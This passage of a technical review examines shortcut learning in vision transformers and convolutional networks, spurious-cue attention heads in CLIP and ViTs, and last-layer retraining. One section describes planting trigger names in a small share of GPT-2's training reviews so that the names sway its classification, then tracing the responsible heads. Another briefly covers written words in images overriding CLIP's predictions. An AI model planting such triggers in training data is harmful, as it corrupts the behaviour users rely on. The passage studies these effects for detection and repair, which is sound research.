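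Le and colleagues used the same learning rate for every network, but this does not guarantee equivalent training. Barsbey and colleagues, for instance, trained ResNet-18 with stochastic gradient descent at rates of up to 0.5. For a Swin Transformer, a vision transformer that restricts attention to local windows, they used a different optimiser and rates of up to 0.0001. Raising the rate also helped the transformer. On CelebA, its average class selectivity ranged from 0.12 to 0.31 and its worst-group accuracy from 41% to 48%.

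### Shortcuts without exceptions

A high learning rate can have the opposite effect when the shortcut predicts the class in every training image. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, inserted a small white square into every training image at a position that depended on the class. They compared accuracy on test images with and without the square. Accuracy dropped most for transformers and least for convolutional networks, with fully connected networks in between. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, had found the same order on the small datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10.

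In both studies, higher learning rates made networks rely more on the square. These results probably differ from those of Barsbey and colleagues because the training data contained no counterexamples. A network that relies on the square makes no mistakes in training, so a large learning rate has no confident errors to amplify. ISIC also partly lacks counterexamples, because no malignant training image has a patch to contradict the rule that patches mean benign. A higher learning rate might therefore help more on Waterbirds than on ISIC, though neither study tested this.

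The ranking of architectures may also hold only for shortcuts based on position. Suhail and colleagues report that transformers without positional encodings, which mark where each patch came from, did almost as well as convolutional networks. But they write the opposite in their abstract, where they single out these transformers as especially prone to shortcuts. The claim in the body of the paper makes more sense, since a transformer without positional information can hardly distinguish one white square from another.

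In a similar example from *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) marked even digits with a white patch in the bottom left corner and odd digits with one in the bottom right. A fully connected network learned to use the white patches and did poorly when their positions were random. A network that processes sections of the image separately and ignores their order couldn't use this shortcut. Global average pooling also discards location, although a convolutional network can still pick up some positional information near the image border. If the networks in Suhail's comparison used such pooling, their resistance could come from difficulty reading positions. That difficulty wouldn't protect them against a watery background, which can be recognised anywhere in the image.

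Suhail and Sethi also reconstructed images from each trained classifier. Reconstructions from convolutional networks kept recognisable features of the original objects, while those from transformers consisted mostly of shortcut artefacts. This difference may not reflect what the networks store, because the method generates images that the classifier assigns to a given class. A network that stored the object's features but gave them little weight in its predictions could produce the same artefacts.

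### Pretraining

Pretraining can reverse the ranking. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) fine-tuned both types of network on Waterbirds after pretraining on either ImageNet-1k (1.3 million images) or ImageNet-21k (12.8 million). The convolutional networks were BiT models, which use ResNets. They measured worst-group accuracy and consistency, which is how often a correct prediction stays the same when the background changes.

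| Network (millions of weights) | Worst group, ImageNet-1k (%) | Worst group, ImageNet-21k (%) | Consistency, ImageNet-1k (%) | Consistency, ImageNet-21k (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base (86) | 44.6 | 89.3 | 71.9 | 93.9 |
| Transformer, small (22) | 46.7 | 85.5 | 74.3 | 93.3 |
| Transformer, tiny (6) | 41.8 | 71.7 | 71.1 | 77.6 |
| BiT, 50 layers, triple width (211) | 60.3 | 80.5 | 77.8 | 92.9 |
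| BiT, 101 layers (43) | 64.9 | 77.5 | 80.8 | 92.2 |
| BiT, 50 layers (24) | 63.5 | 75.1 | 78.7 | 88.9 |

The small transformer and the standard 50-layer BiT have similar numbers of weights. The transformer's worst-group accuracy was 17 points lower than BiT's after pretraining on ImageNet-1k, but 10 points higher after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. The amount of data may not be the only reason for this reversal, because the transformers pretrained on ImageNet-1k were DeiT models, which also use different data augmentation.

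Accuracy in the worst group seems to partly reflect how well a network recognises birds. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the base transformer beat the widest BiT by 9 points in worst-group accuracy but by only 1 point in consistency. The two networks were therefore almost equally sensitive to a change of background, at least on birds they classified correctly.

Fine-tuning also matters. Le and colleagues started a DeiT from ImageNet-1k weights, and it reached 66% accuracy in the worst group, while none of the three DeiT sizes in Ghosal and colleagues' study exceeded 47%. This difference of about 20 points is much larger than the 3-point difference between DeiT and ResNet-50 in Le and colleagues' results.

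Kang and colleagues isolated the effect of training more directly by comparing three versions of the same architecture, ViT-B/16, on ImageNet. One was trained with labels throughout. The other two were first trained without labels, one by matching the outputs of a teacher network (DINO) and the other by reconstructing hidden parts of images (MAE). For each image, they removed the 196 patches one at a time and measured how much the network's confidence in the correct class fell. They divided the average drop for patches outside the object's bounding box by the average drop for those inside.

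On images that all three networks classified correctly, the ratio was 0.54 for the network trained with labels, 0.33 for DINO and 0.61 for MAE. Changing only the training method almost doubled the relative influence of the surroundings between DINO and MAE. However, a bounding box only roughly marks the core feature, and this experiment again measured how much the network relies on the surroundings, not how it stores them.

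The result matters for the comparison between neurons and directions because DINOv2 is a successor to DINO. This style of training, rather than the transformer architecture, might explain why Darbinyan and colleagues found no clearly spurious neurons in DINOv2. The low scores of the ViT-B/16 in Le and colleagues' study are some evidence against this explanation, but only if they reflect the model's neurons and not the heatmaps.

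Some shortcuts also seem to come from the dataset, regardless of the architecture. In all three of Kang and colleagues' transformers, "space bar" was among the three classes with the highest ratio between the influence of the top patch outside the box and that of the top patch inside it. Singla and Feizi had found only spurious neurons for the same class in a robust ResNet-50.

### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

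A controlled comparison would pretrain both architectures on the same images, with the same objective and augmentation, or start both from random weights. It would then fine-tune them on the same images, including the same counterexamples. The same learning rate can affect different networks differently, so it would be better to train each network at a range of rates and compare those that recognise the core feature equally well on neutral backgrounds and rely equally on the shortcut. Otherwise, an apparent difference in storage could mean that one network had learned less about birds or more about water.

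Each architecture also needs a control trained on group-balanced data, like the one Chew and Wang used for their ResNet. Without one for transformers, we don't know whether their neurons would look just as mixed when the background doesn't predict the label.

Chew and Wang's core effect percentage would also be a fairer measure than the neuron spurious score. It doesn't need a heatmap or a threshold, and it counts decreases in activation as well as increases. Kang and colleagues' method of removing patches could also measure effects on single neurons, but only in transformers, because part of the input can't simply be left out of a convolutional network.

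Researchers would then need to repeat the measurements after randomly rotating each layer and along directions fitted to the two features. If transformers matched convolutional networks along fitted directions but not by neuron, the architectures would differ in how closely the features align with individual neurons, not in how well they separate the features. To help find the cause, researchers could test intermediate designs, such as a transformer that averages its patch vectors instead of using a summary token, or a convolutional network with no ReLU before its final pooling.

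## Do vision transformers keep shortcuts in particular attention heads?

A transformer may compute the shortcut in only a few places even if its last layer has no clearly spurious neurons. Attention heads are a natural place to look because each one adds its own vector to the residual stream, and researchers can measure or remove that vector separately.

### How the heads add up

The summary token's final state, which the classifier reads, is a sum to which each head adds

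r = Σ a[i] × V z[i], summed over the image patches and the summary token itself,

where z[i] is the vector at position i, a[i] is the share of attention that the summary token gives to it, and V is a matrix belonging to the head. The rest comes from the MLPs, small feed-forward networks that follow the attention heads in each layer. Because the classifier is linear, a class score splits into one contribution per head and one per MLP, plus a small part from the token's starting vector. (A normalisation step rescales the total, but its scale can be treated as fixed for each image.)

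Suppose that, for an image of a waterbird on land, one head adds 0.5 to the waterbird score, another subtracts 0.8, and everything else adds 0.1. The total is −0.2, so the network classifies the image as a landbird. If the second head responds only to the background and its contribution averages zero over the dataset, replacing its contribution with that average (mean-ablation) raises the total to 0.6 and corrects the classification. If a single head had instead responded to both bird and background, producing the combined −0.3, removing it would also have removed the bird's contribution to the score.

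The sum includes only direct effects. A head also changes the input to later layers, and replacing its term in the sum does not remove that influence. A head is a much coarser unit than a neuron. It adds a vector with hundreds of coordinates, so it can encode the bird and the background along different directions.

### Location heads in CLIP

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, applied this sum to three sizes of CLIP. CLIP needs no trained classifier because it picks the class whose caption vector is most similar to the image's. Replacing the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 1–3 points. Most of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers, and the early ones mattered little.

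To find out what each of these heads does, the researchers collected 3,498 short image descriptions from ChatGPT. For each head, an algorithm picked the description whose direction accounted for the most variation in the head's output across images, removed that direction from the output, and repeated the search. One head's top descriptions were all about shapes, another's about letters, and another's about places, such as a park, a subway station and a lake. Other heads had no clear theme.

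The researchers then mean-ablated every head they had labelled as responding to location and tested CLIP on Waterbirds. As a control, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result. The last two columns below show accuracy on the usual background minus accuracy on the unusual one, which measures how much the usual background helps.

| CLIP model | Worst group, unchanged (%) | Random heads removed (%) | Location heads removed (%) | Background advantage, waterbirds (points) | Background advantage, landbirds (points) |
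|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 22.6 → −1.1 | 50.5 → 36.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 | 26.9 → 14.3 | 47.1 → 22.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 32.6 → 19.0 | 25.4 → 10.1 |

Removing location heads worked better than the best random removal in every model. In ViT-L/14, removing them hardly changed accuracy on birds against their usual backgrounds, so it took away much of the background's influence and left the bird recognisable. This is good evidence that spurious and core features are partly stored in different heads.

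A sizeable background advantage still remained after the ablation, except for waterbirds in ViT-B/16. Some of it may come from heads without a location label, and some from the indirect effects that this kind of ablation leaves in place. ViT-H/14's worst-group accuracy was low partly because the ablated model was poor at identifying waterbirds on any background, recognising only 62.3% of them even on water.

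### Finding the heads from CLIP's mistakes

Labelling heads by hand is slow and subjective. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) used the model's errors instead. For each minority image, they found the head that contributed most to the difference between the two class scores. They classed heads that ranked first more often in misclassified images as shortcut heads, and those that ranked first more often in correctly classified images as bird heads.

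They mean-ablated the shortcut heads and amplified the bird heads. For the amplification, they asked GPT-4o to list visual differences between waterbirds and landbirds and used CLIP's text encoder to turn each difference into a direction u. They then doubled the component of each bird head's output along u by adding the output's projection onto u.

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (%) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
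|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 49.7 | 44.5 | 50.3 |
| Shortcut heads ablated | 62.5 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Bird heads amplified | 67.3 | 72.9 | 69.7 |
| Both | 73.3 | 74.6 | 71.3 |
| Both, on random heads | 36.9 | 15.2 | 43.1 |
| Same directions amplified in the whole output | 45.6 | 45.2 | 42.8 |

Ablation alone raised accuracy by 7–13 points, and amplification raised it by more. In ViT-L/14, the method selected a single shortcut head, and ablating it raised accuracy to 51.8%. When Yeo and colleagues repeated the removal of hand-labelled location heads on the same model, accuracy reached 61.8%, so the selected head carries only part of the shortcut.

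The last row is the most informative about separation. Amplifying the GPT-4o directions in CLIP's whole output did not help, or made things worse, while amplifying the same directions in the bird heads alone gained 18–28 points. The same direction seems to carry different information depending on which head produced it. Bird and background can overlap along a direction in the final vector and still be easier to separate before the heads' outputs are added together. Some of the directions may have described habitats, since the paper's example of a pair of differences is "water background" and "land background", which would help explain why amplifying them everywhere failed.

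The random-head control doesn't isolate the effect of ablation, because it combined ablation with amplification. In a second experiment, on gender and occupation, Yeo and colleagues measured how far CLIP's accuracy differed between images of men and women in the same job. For the ten most biased occupations, ablating the gender heads of ViT-B/16 lowered the difference from 74.0 to 43.9 points, but the random-head control lowered it further, to 30.5. The control also lowered the difference more than ablation alone did in the two larger models. The difference can shrink because accuracy falls for both groups, so a smaller difference doesn't show that the right heads were found.

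The shortcut heads located on Waterbirds were also of limited use elsewhere. Reusing them together with amplification raised accuracy by 0.2–1.1 points on photographs of animals in unusual habitats, where the model chose among 1,000 classes.

### Background heads and association heads

The heads that cause errors on Waterbirds aren't necessarily the ones that recognise backgrounds. Yeo and colleagues repeated their search with the background as the label to predict and found different heads. In ViT-L/14, the top background head was the one whose descriptions Gandelsman and colleagues had summarised as "Locations". The shortcut head was in the next layer, and its top descriptions included dogs, soaring birds, swimming fish and boats.

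Ablating the background heads made CLIP much worse at naming the background. Ablating the shortcut heads did far less damage on that task and caused only a small drop when CLIP had to name the bird and the background together. Yeo and colleagues conclude that the shortcut heads store the association between bird and background. When they estimated which caption words each set of heads responded to, the shortcut heads responded to words for both birds and habitats.

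A simpler explanation is that two heads can both detect water but write along different directions. One writes mostly along the direction for "water", which hardly affects the choice between "waterbird" and "landbird". The other writes along the direction that separates the two birds, so only this head causes classification errors, but it needn't store separate knowledge of how water relates to the bird classes. Under either explanation, the head that matters most for the shortcut seems to carry information about both the background and the bird, so ablating it could also remove some information about the bird.

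Gender showed no such division. The same heads identified gender and biased the choice of occupation. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a background fills more of the image, while gender is part of the person.

Like the models in the experiments by Darbinyan and colleagues, none of these models had been trained on Waterbirds, so they provide limited evidence about learned shortcuts.

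### Attention from the lesion to the colour patch

Le and colleagues examined a transformer that had learned its shortcut in training, the ViT-B/16 they fine-tuned on ISIC. They chose an image patch on the lesion and mapped how strongly attention linked it to every other part of the image. In layers 8 and 9, the links to the colour patch were strong even when averaged over all heads. Within layer 9, they came mainly from heads 4, 5, 6 and 12. Le and colleagues conclude that the network encodes the lesion and the colour patch jointly.

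The maps show that information could pass between the two regions, but not that the prediction uses it. In the formula above, a[i] is only one factor in a head's output. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the colour patch, whose vector would add 0.1 to the malignant score at full attention, and 20% to the lesion, whose vector would add 2.0. The colour patch then contributes 0.08 and the lesion 0.40, although an attention map would show the colour patch four times brighter.

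The path to the prediction is also longer here, because the maps start from a patch on the lesion, not from the summary token. Information that the lesion's vector gains in layer 9 affects the classifier only if attention passes it to the summary token in a later layer. By then, the vectors at both places already include information from the rest of the image, so their locations don't reliably indicate what they contain.

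Le and colleagues did not ablate these heads. They show the maps for an example image and do not compare them with maps from a network trained on balanced data. A bright colour patch might attract attention whether or not it predicts the diagnosis.

### A head that attends to text on chest X-rays

Written text in images is a promising candidate for a shortcut handled by dedicated heads. *Dyslexify* (2025) reports that CLIP's attention layers add readable information about written words to the summary token, while its MLPs seem to remove or obscure it. Zeroing the contributions of selected heads defends against images in which a written word overrides the object. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) proposes a narrower repair that keeps the heads but turns their attention away from the image patches.

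In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) searched all 144 heads of a ViT-Base/16 trained on ImageNet-21k for one that attends to the text hospitals stamp on X-rays. On the first X-ray, head 10 of layer 8 (L8H10) gave 34.6% of its attention to a single patch with text in the top-left corner. Evenly spread attention would give each patch 0.5%, and no other head gave any patch more than 12.4%.

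They then ran the model on 200 X-rays from a COVID-19 collection. For each image, they divided L8H10's average attention in the top-left 3 × 3 patches by its average attention in the central 6 × 6 patches, which approximate the lung area. They counted an image as affected if this ratio was above 2, as it was for 123 images (62%). They repeated the test on a second X-ray collection and searched two other transformers for similar heads.

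| Model and X-ray collection | Head | Affected images | Mean ratio, affected | Mean ratio, unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base/16, COVID-19 | L8H10 | 62% | 57.5 | 0.77 |
| ViT-Base/16, NIH ChestX-ray14 | L8H10 | 79% | 34.9 | 0.92 |
| DeiT-Base, COVID-19 | L9H2 | 88% | 11.8 | 1.11 |
| ViT-Large/16, COVID-19 | L8H8 | 80% | 16.2 | 0.53 |

The clean separation Muhumuza and Kalenzi emphasise between the two groups was guaranteed, because they sorted the images by the same ratio that they then compared. A ratio can also be large because the lungs get very little attention. In affected images, the nine corner patches each received about 1.6% of L8H10's attention, 15% in total, so most of it went elsewhere. The paper doesn't report how often other heads pass the same threshold, so it is hard to judge how unusual 62% is.

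The head may also respond to contrast more than to text. Affected images had more contrast in the corner but not more edges (p = 0.622), which text would normally add. Muhumuza and Kalenzi describe L8H10 as a "corner-contrast detector", and they don't report which images had text in the corner.

To test whether the corner's content caused the effect, they filled it in with texture copied from its surroundings, a method called inpainting. The head's attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Its attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in affected images and stayed about the same (a factor of 0.99) in the others. Part of this rise is automatic, because a head's attention adds up to one. If the corner holds 15% and loses all of it, every other patch gains by a factor of about 1.18. The experiment still shows that something in the corner draws the head's attention,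 but not that the head's output affects a diagnosis.

### Why ablating the head changed so little

The ImageNet model didn't make diagnoses, so corner text wasn't a shortcut in it. Muhumuza and Kalenzi therefore tested a ViT that someone else had fine-tuned to classify chest X-rays into five categories. Ablating L8H10 changed the predicted label in 10 of 200 images. Labels changed in 4.9% of affected images and 5.2% of the others, and their test found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.340). In a second classifier, for pneumonia, only one label changed.

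They then removed heads L7H2 and L9H3 as well. About 10% of labels changed, and again the labels of affected images were no more likely to change than those of other images (9.8% against 11.7%, p = 0.532). They conclude that the network stores the text signal redundantly, in more components than they found, and that testing a model's outputs can't reveal it.

Redundancy is plausible in this kind of model. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, replaced the contributions of whole layers with their averages, starting from the last. Accuracy on ImageNet soon fell to zero in CLIP and DINOv2, but in four transformers trained on ImageNet it reached zero only after they had replaced more than half the layers. They also found that one component often encodes several features and that several components often encode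 the same feature. The clear head-level effects in CLIP may therefore not carry over to other vision transformers.

But the null result fits a simpler explanation, that the classifier doesn't use what L8H10 reads. Muhumuza and Kalenzi say that removing three heads rules this out, but it would do so only if the text were known to affect the predictions. They never tested that, though they could have run the classifier on the inpainted X-rays. If removing the text changed the diagnosis and removing the heads did not, information about the text would have to reach the output by another route. If neither changed it, there would be no shortcut for the heads to carry.

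Redundancy wouldn't necessarily hide the signal either. Suppose ten heads each add 0.3 to the score for pneumonia when text is present. Removing one would change few labels, but it would lower the score by 0.3 in images with text and leave the other scores unchanged. The reported p-values probably come from comparing such shifts in confidence, because label-change rates as close as 4.9% and 5.2% would give a p-value near 0.9. If so, they are some evidence against simple redundancy, although later layers could still compensate for a missing head.

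Other features of the experiment make it hard to interpret:

- L7H2 and L9H3 qualified because their attention was concentrated, and the paper doesn't show that they attend to text. Both mostly attend to nearby patches.
- The 5% and 10% of changed labels may reflect general damage, since there was no control with random heads.
- A changed label can be a correction or a new error, and the paper doesn't report accuracy.
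- The samples are small. Six affected and four unaffected images changed label in the first test, so even a doubling of the rate in affected images could have gone unnoticed.

The head's behaviour survived fine-tuning. Muhumuza and Kalenzi trained all 12 layers on 200 X-rays for 15 epochs, and 121 of the 123 affected images remained affected. They suggest that training may entrench the behaviour, because the number of affected images rose from 123 to 125. But the mean ratio over all images fell from 35.6 to 29.2, which is evidence against this. The behaviour may have persisted because the fine-tuning used so few images and a small learning rate.

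### Shortcut heads in a text classifier

An experiment on a language model gives an example of firmer evidence. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. To plant a shortcut, they inserted one actor's name into some positive training reviews and another's into some negative ones, affecting about 0.3% of the reviews. Before examining the model's internals, they checked that it used the names. Putting the name planted in negative reviews into positive ones lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the name planted in positive reviews into negative ones lowered it from 70% to 33%.

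They then ran the model on pairs of reviews that were identical except that one contained the shortcut name and the other a neutral name of the same length and gender. They copied one component's activation at a time from one run into the other and measured how much this changed the difference between the two label scores. Head 2 of layer 11 had the largest effect, and two heads in layer 10 had smaller effects. These heads read information about the name that earlier MLPs, especially the first, had added at the name's position.

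Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether this route was enough to produce the shortcut. They ran reviews with a neutral name and copied in only the activations along the route from a run with the "bad" actor's name. This reproduced a little over half of the drop in accuracy that the actual name caused in positive reviews and 69% of the gain it caused in negative ones, so the rest of the effect must travel by other routes. They also report that switching off the shortcut heads greatly reduced the effect of the names with little harm to the rest of the classification.

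The layer 11 head also attended more to the shortcut names than to neutral ones, so in this case its attention was consistent with its effect. Names are unusually easy shortcuts to isolate because they take up only a few words and the rest of the review can stay the same. Researchers could run a similar experiment on a vision transformer by stamping text on X-rays of one class during training, then copying activations between stamped and unstamped versions of the same test image.

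## Does the success of last-layer retraining show that features are separate?

Last-layer retraining changes only how the classifier combines the penultimate neurons, yet it often removes most of the harm a shortcut causes. This could be because the spurious feature has its own neurons, but retraining can also work when it doesn't.

### The procedure

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), the version that Kirichenko and colleagues introduced, has five steps:

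1. Train the network on the skewed data in the standard way. Freeze it and discard the final linear classifier.
2. Build a group-balanced set from held-out images by keeping the whole of the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others.
3. Record the penultimate activations for these images, and rescale each neuron to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
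4. Fit a new classifier by logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

With labels y of +1 or −1, activations z, weights w and an intercept b, the fourth step minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−y(w · z + b))) + α Σ |w[j]|,

where the first sum runs over images and the second over neurons. The second term is the L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Its strength, α, is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the classifier on half the held-out data, chose the α with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refitted on everything.

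The penalty matters because the balanced set is small. On Waterbirds it has about 500 images, while a ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate neurons. Removing the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7%. On CelebA, averaging three fits raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 88.6%.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Worst group, before → after (%) | Average, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
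| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| CelebA | Gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Negation words | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| CivilComments | Mentions of identity groups | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

These results were within 3 points of group DRO, which trains the whole network with group labels and concentrates on the group with the highest loss. A Waterbirds network originally trained with a stronger penalty on large weights had only 24.1% accuracy on its worst group, but retraining its last layer raised this to 88.0%. A network's worst-group accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what its last layer contains.

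### How much standard training learns about the core feature

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that standard training already learns the core features well, but that the classifier weights them poorly. They report this even for networks that saw no minority images in training. On Waterbirds, such a network scored 31.9% on its worst group, and refitting its last layer on balanced data raised this to 89.9%.

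Much of the information about birds comes from ImageNet, though. The table gives worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining on frozen features produced in three different ways.

| Frozen network | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet only | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| Trained on the task from random weights | 53.9 | 85.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet, then on the task | 92.9 | 88.3 |

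On Waterbirds, training on the skewed data added only 4 points over ImageNet pretraining alone. CelebA is better evidence for the claim, because a network trained only on the skewed portraits reached 85.0%.

Decoding can also succeed by using features that a network learned for another task. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on only the digit halves of Dominoes images, then refitted the last layer to predict the other half. Accuracy was 92.5% when the other half was also a digit, 92.1% when it was a piece of clothing, and 61.4% when it was a car or truck. Networks trained on the full images, with the shortcut holding 95% or 99% of the time, did better on all three versions, so they had learned something about the core feature.

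### Why the new data must be balanced

Some researchers had reported gains from retraining on held-out data as skewed as the training set. If those gains were real, retraining would favour core features for some reason other than balanced data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this on two image and two text datasets. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the original training and the retraining, keeping the amount of data constant.

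Last-layer retraining clearly beat standard training only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. The earlier gains came from differences like this. For example, the Waterbirds validation set is more balanced than the training set, and some methods achieve a similar effect by giving extra weight to the examples that the first network got wrong.

Hill and colleagues found that activations still varied within classes after more than three times the usual number of training steps. They had at first suspected neural collapse, in which the activations of all images in a class converge on one point. Complete collapse would erase the difference between a waterbird on land and one on water. The remaining variation means that the last layer keeps information beyond the label, and retraining on balanced data changes which part of that information the classifier uses. This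 would be true whether the features occupied separate neurons or only separate directions.

### Two explanations for one result

Suppose each neuron is z[j] = a[j]c + b[j]s, where c and s are +1 or −1 for the core and spurious features. The classifier's score is then

(Σ w[j]a[j]) × c + (Σ w[j]b[j]) × s.

The classifier ignores the background only if the second sum is zero. One way to achieve this is to give zero weight to every neuron with a sizeable b[j]. Qiu and colleagues favour this explanation, and it fits their Boolean tasks, where retraining almost eliminated the weights on spurious neurons. The other way is to keep mixed neurons and choose weights so that their spurious parts cancel.

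Accuracy depends only on the two sums, so we can't tell from better accuracy after retraining which of these happened. The improvement does show that some weighted combination of neurons predicts the core feature with little interference from the spurious one. This is evidence that the features lie in approximately separate directions, but not that they are stored in separate neurons.

Last-layer retraining can also work when the core and spurious features occupy the same part of the image. On Colored MNIST, where digit and colour share the same pixels, it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6% when 95% of training digits had the usual colour. A network trained on data without the correlation reached 94.5%.

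### Weights that become zero

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and ISIC to find out which neurons the new classifier uses. Retraining set an average of 65% of the last-layer weights to zero on Waterbirds and 96% on ISIC. Le et al. took this to mean that retraining switches off many irrelevant features.

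The L1 penalty would produce many zeros whatever the neurons stored, because a fit with this penalty normally has no more non-zero weights than training images. The balanced ISIC set had at most 240 images, so at least 1,808 of the 2,048 weights, or 88%, had to be zero. For a single fit to 500 Waterbirds images, the minimum is 76%, though averaging fits to different subsets would lower that minimum. The penalty also tends to keep one of several similar neurons and drop the rest, so a neuron with zero weight may be a redundant bird detector.

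Le and colleagues also looked at where individual neurons were active in the ISIC images, and found three types:

- Spurious-only neurons responded to the colour patch, or to irrelevant areas such as the image border, and hardly at all to the lesion. Their example came from the neurons with zero weight.
- Core-only neurons stayed on the lesion even when a patch was present. Their example came from the neurons with large weights.
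- Mixed neurons focused on the lesion in images without a patch and switched to the patch when there was one. The retrained classifier kept some of these.

They show examples of each type but no counts. They looked for spurious neurons among the discarded ones and for core neurons among those with large weights, so we can't tell whether the discarded neurons were more spurious overall. They also warn that activation maps may be inaccurate and that the ISIC findings may not apply to other datasets.

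The 2023 study treats the surviving mixed neurons as a sign that the classifier's reasoning may still be flawed, although a mixed neuron does no harm if others cancel its response to the patch. Maps that combined all the neurons according to their new weights are more informative. In some images these maps still highlighted the patch, but less strongly than the lesion, so any cancellation was incomplete.

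### A possible new shortcut in the ISIC results

The accuracies in the 2023 study also show how retraining affected each group.

| Group | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 72.9 | 92.6 |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5 | 95.1 |
| Landbird on water | 86.5 | 91.3 |
| Landbird on land | 99.6 | 95.6 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, inserted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |
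| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |

On Waterbirds, the background's effect nearly disappeared. Its advantage fell from 23.7 to 2.5 points for waterbirds and from 13.1 to 4.2 for landbirds.

The ISIC results are harder to interpret. Before retraining, the network recognised malignant lesions equally well with and without a patch, so the patch wasn't causing it to miss cancers. In images without a patch, retraining raised accuracy by 21 points on malignant lesions and lowered it by 17 on benign ones, so the average of the two rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. Most of this change looks like a lower threshold for diagnosing cancer, probably because about 12% of the training images were malignant, compared with half of the balanced set. Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose to 85.8%, but they define the worst group as the one that was worst before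 retraining. The lowest accuracy after retraining was 77.7%, for benign lesions without a patch.

After retraining, accuracy on malignant images was 98.6% with an inserted patch and 85.8% without one, so the patch seems to help the network recognise cancer. In the balanced set, every patch on a malignant image was pasted in, while every patch on a benign image was real. If the network can tell pasted patches from real ones, the kind of patch predicts the label perfectly, and retraining may have replaced one shortcut with another. This would also explain why accuracy was higher with a patch in both classes, although benign lesions with natural patches, which come from a study of children, may simply be easier to classify.

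### Spurious scores before and after

Le and colleagues (2025) compared the mean neuron spurious score before and after DFR, apparently counting only neurons with non-zero weights for the second mean.

| Network and dataset | Worst-group accuracy | Weights set to zero | Mean spurious score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ISIC | 0.37 → 0.71 | 80% | 0.40 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 0.46 → 0.82 | 52% | 0.45 → 0.42 |
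| ViT-B/16, ISIC | 0.16 → 0.76 | 89% | 0.23 → 0.26 |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 0.66 → 0.86 | 37% | 0.14 → 0.14 |

In ResNet-18 on ISIC, retraining kept about 102 of the 512 neurons, and their mean score was almost the same as that of the whole layer, much as it would be for 102 neurons chosen at random. If retraining had mainly discarded spurious neurons, the mean should have fallen clearly. The score is sensitive to such a change, since it fell to 0.18 when Le and colleagues used PruSC, which prunes weights throughout the network. They conclude that retraining works by changing how neurons interact, without eliminating the spurious features.

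The transformer's gain on ISIC is the largest in the table, even though Le and colleagues found no clear set of spurious neurons to switch off in it. The doubts about heatmaps in transformers make this less certain, and the ISIC gains may partly come from the inserted patches.

Another weakness is that the mean counts every remaining neuron equally, whatever its weight. Suppose a classifier keeps 50 neurons with a score of 0.7 and 50 with a score of 0.1. If the first 50 have weights of 0.01 and the others have weights of 1, the more spurious neurons barely affect the output. The plain mean would be 0.4, but weighting each score by the size of the neuron's weight would give about 0.11. The scores are therefore good evidence that retraining doesn't set weights to zero according to how spurious the neurons are, but weaker evidence about the sizes of the weights that remain.

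### What cancellation costs

Chew and Wang describe a trade-off in which the classifier must either keep a mixed neuron, along with its spurious part, or suppress it and lose the core part. Cancellation seems to avoid this. Take two mixed neurons, z1 = c + s and z2 = c + 0.5s. Weights of −1 and 2 give

−z1 + 2z2 = −c − s + 2c + s = c,

but these weights also amplify noise. If each neuron has independent noise with a variance of 1, the noise in the combination has a variance of (−1)² + 2² = 5. With bell-shaped noise and a cutoff at zero, the accuracies are as follows.

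| Classifier uses | Noise variance | Accuracy on usual backgrounds | Accuracy on unusual backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean neuron containing only c | 1 | 84% | 84% |
| −z1 + 2z2 | 5 | 67% | 67% |
| z2 alone | 1 | 93% | 69% |

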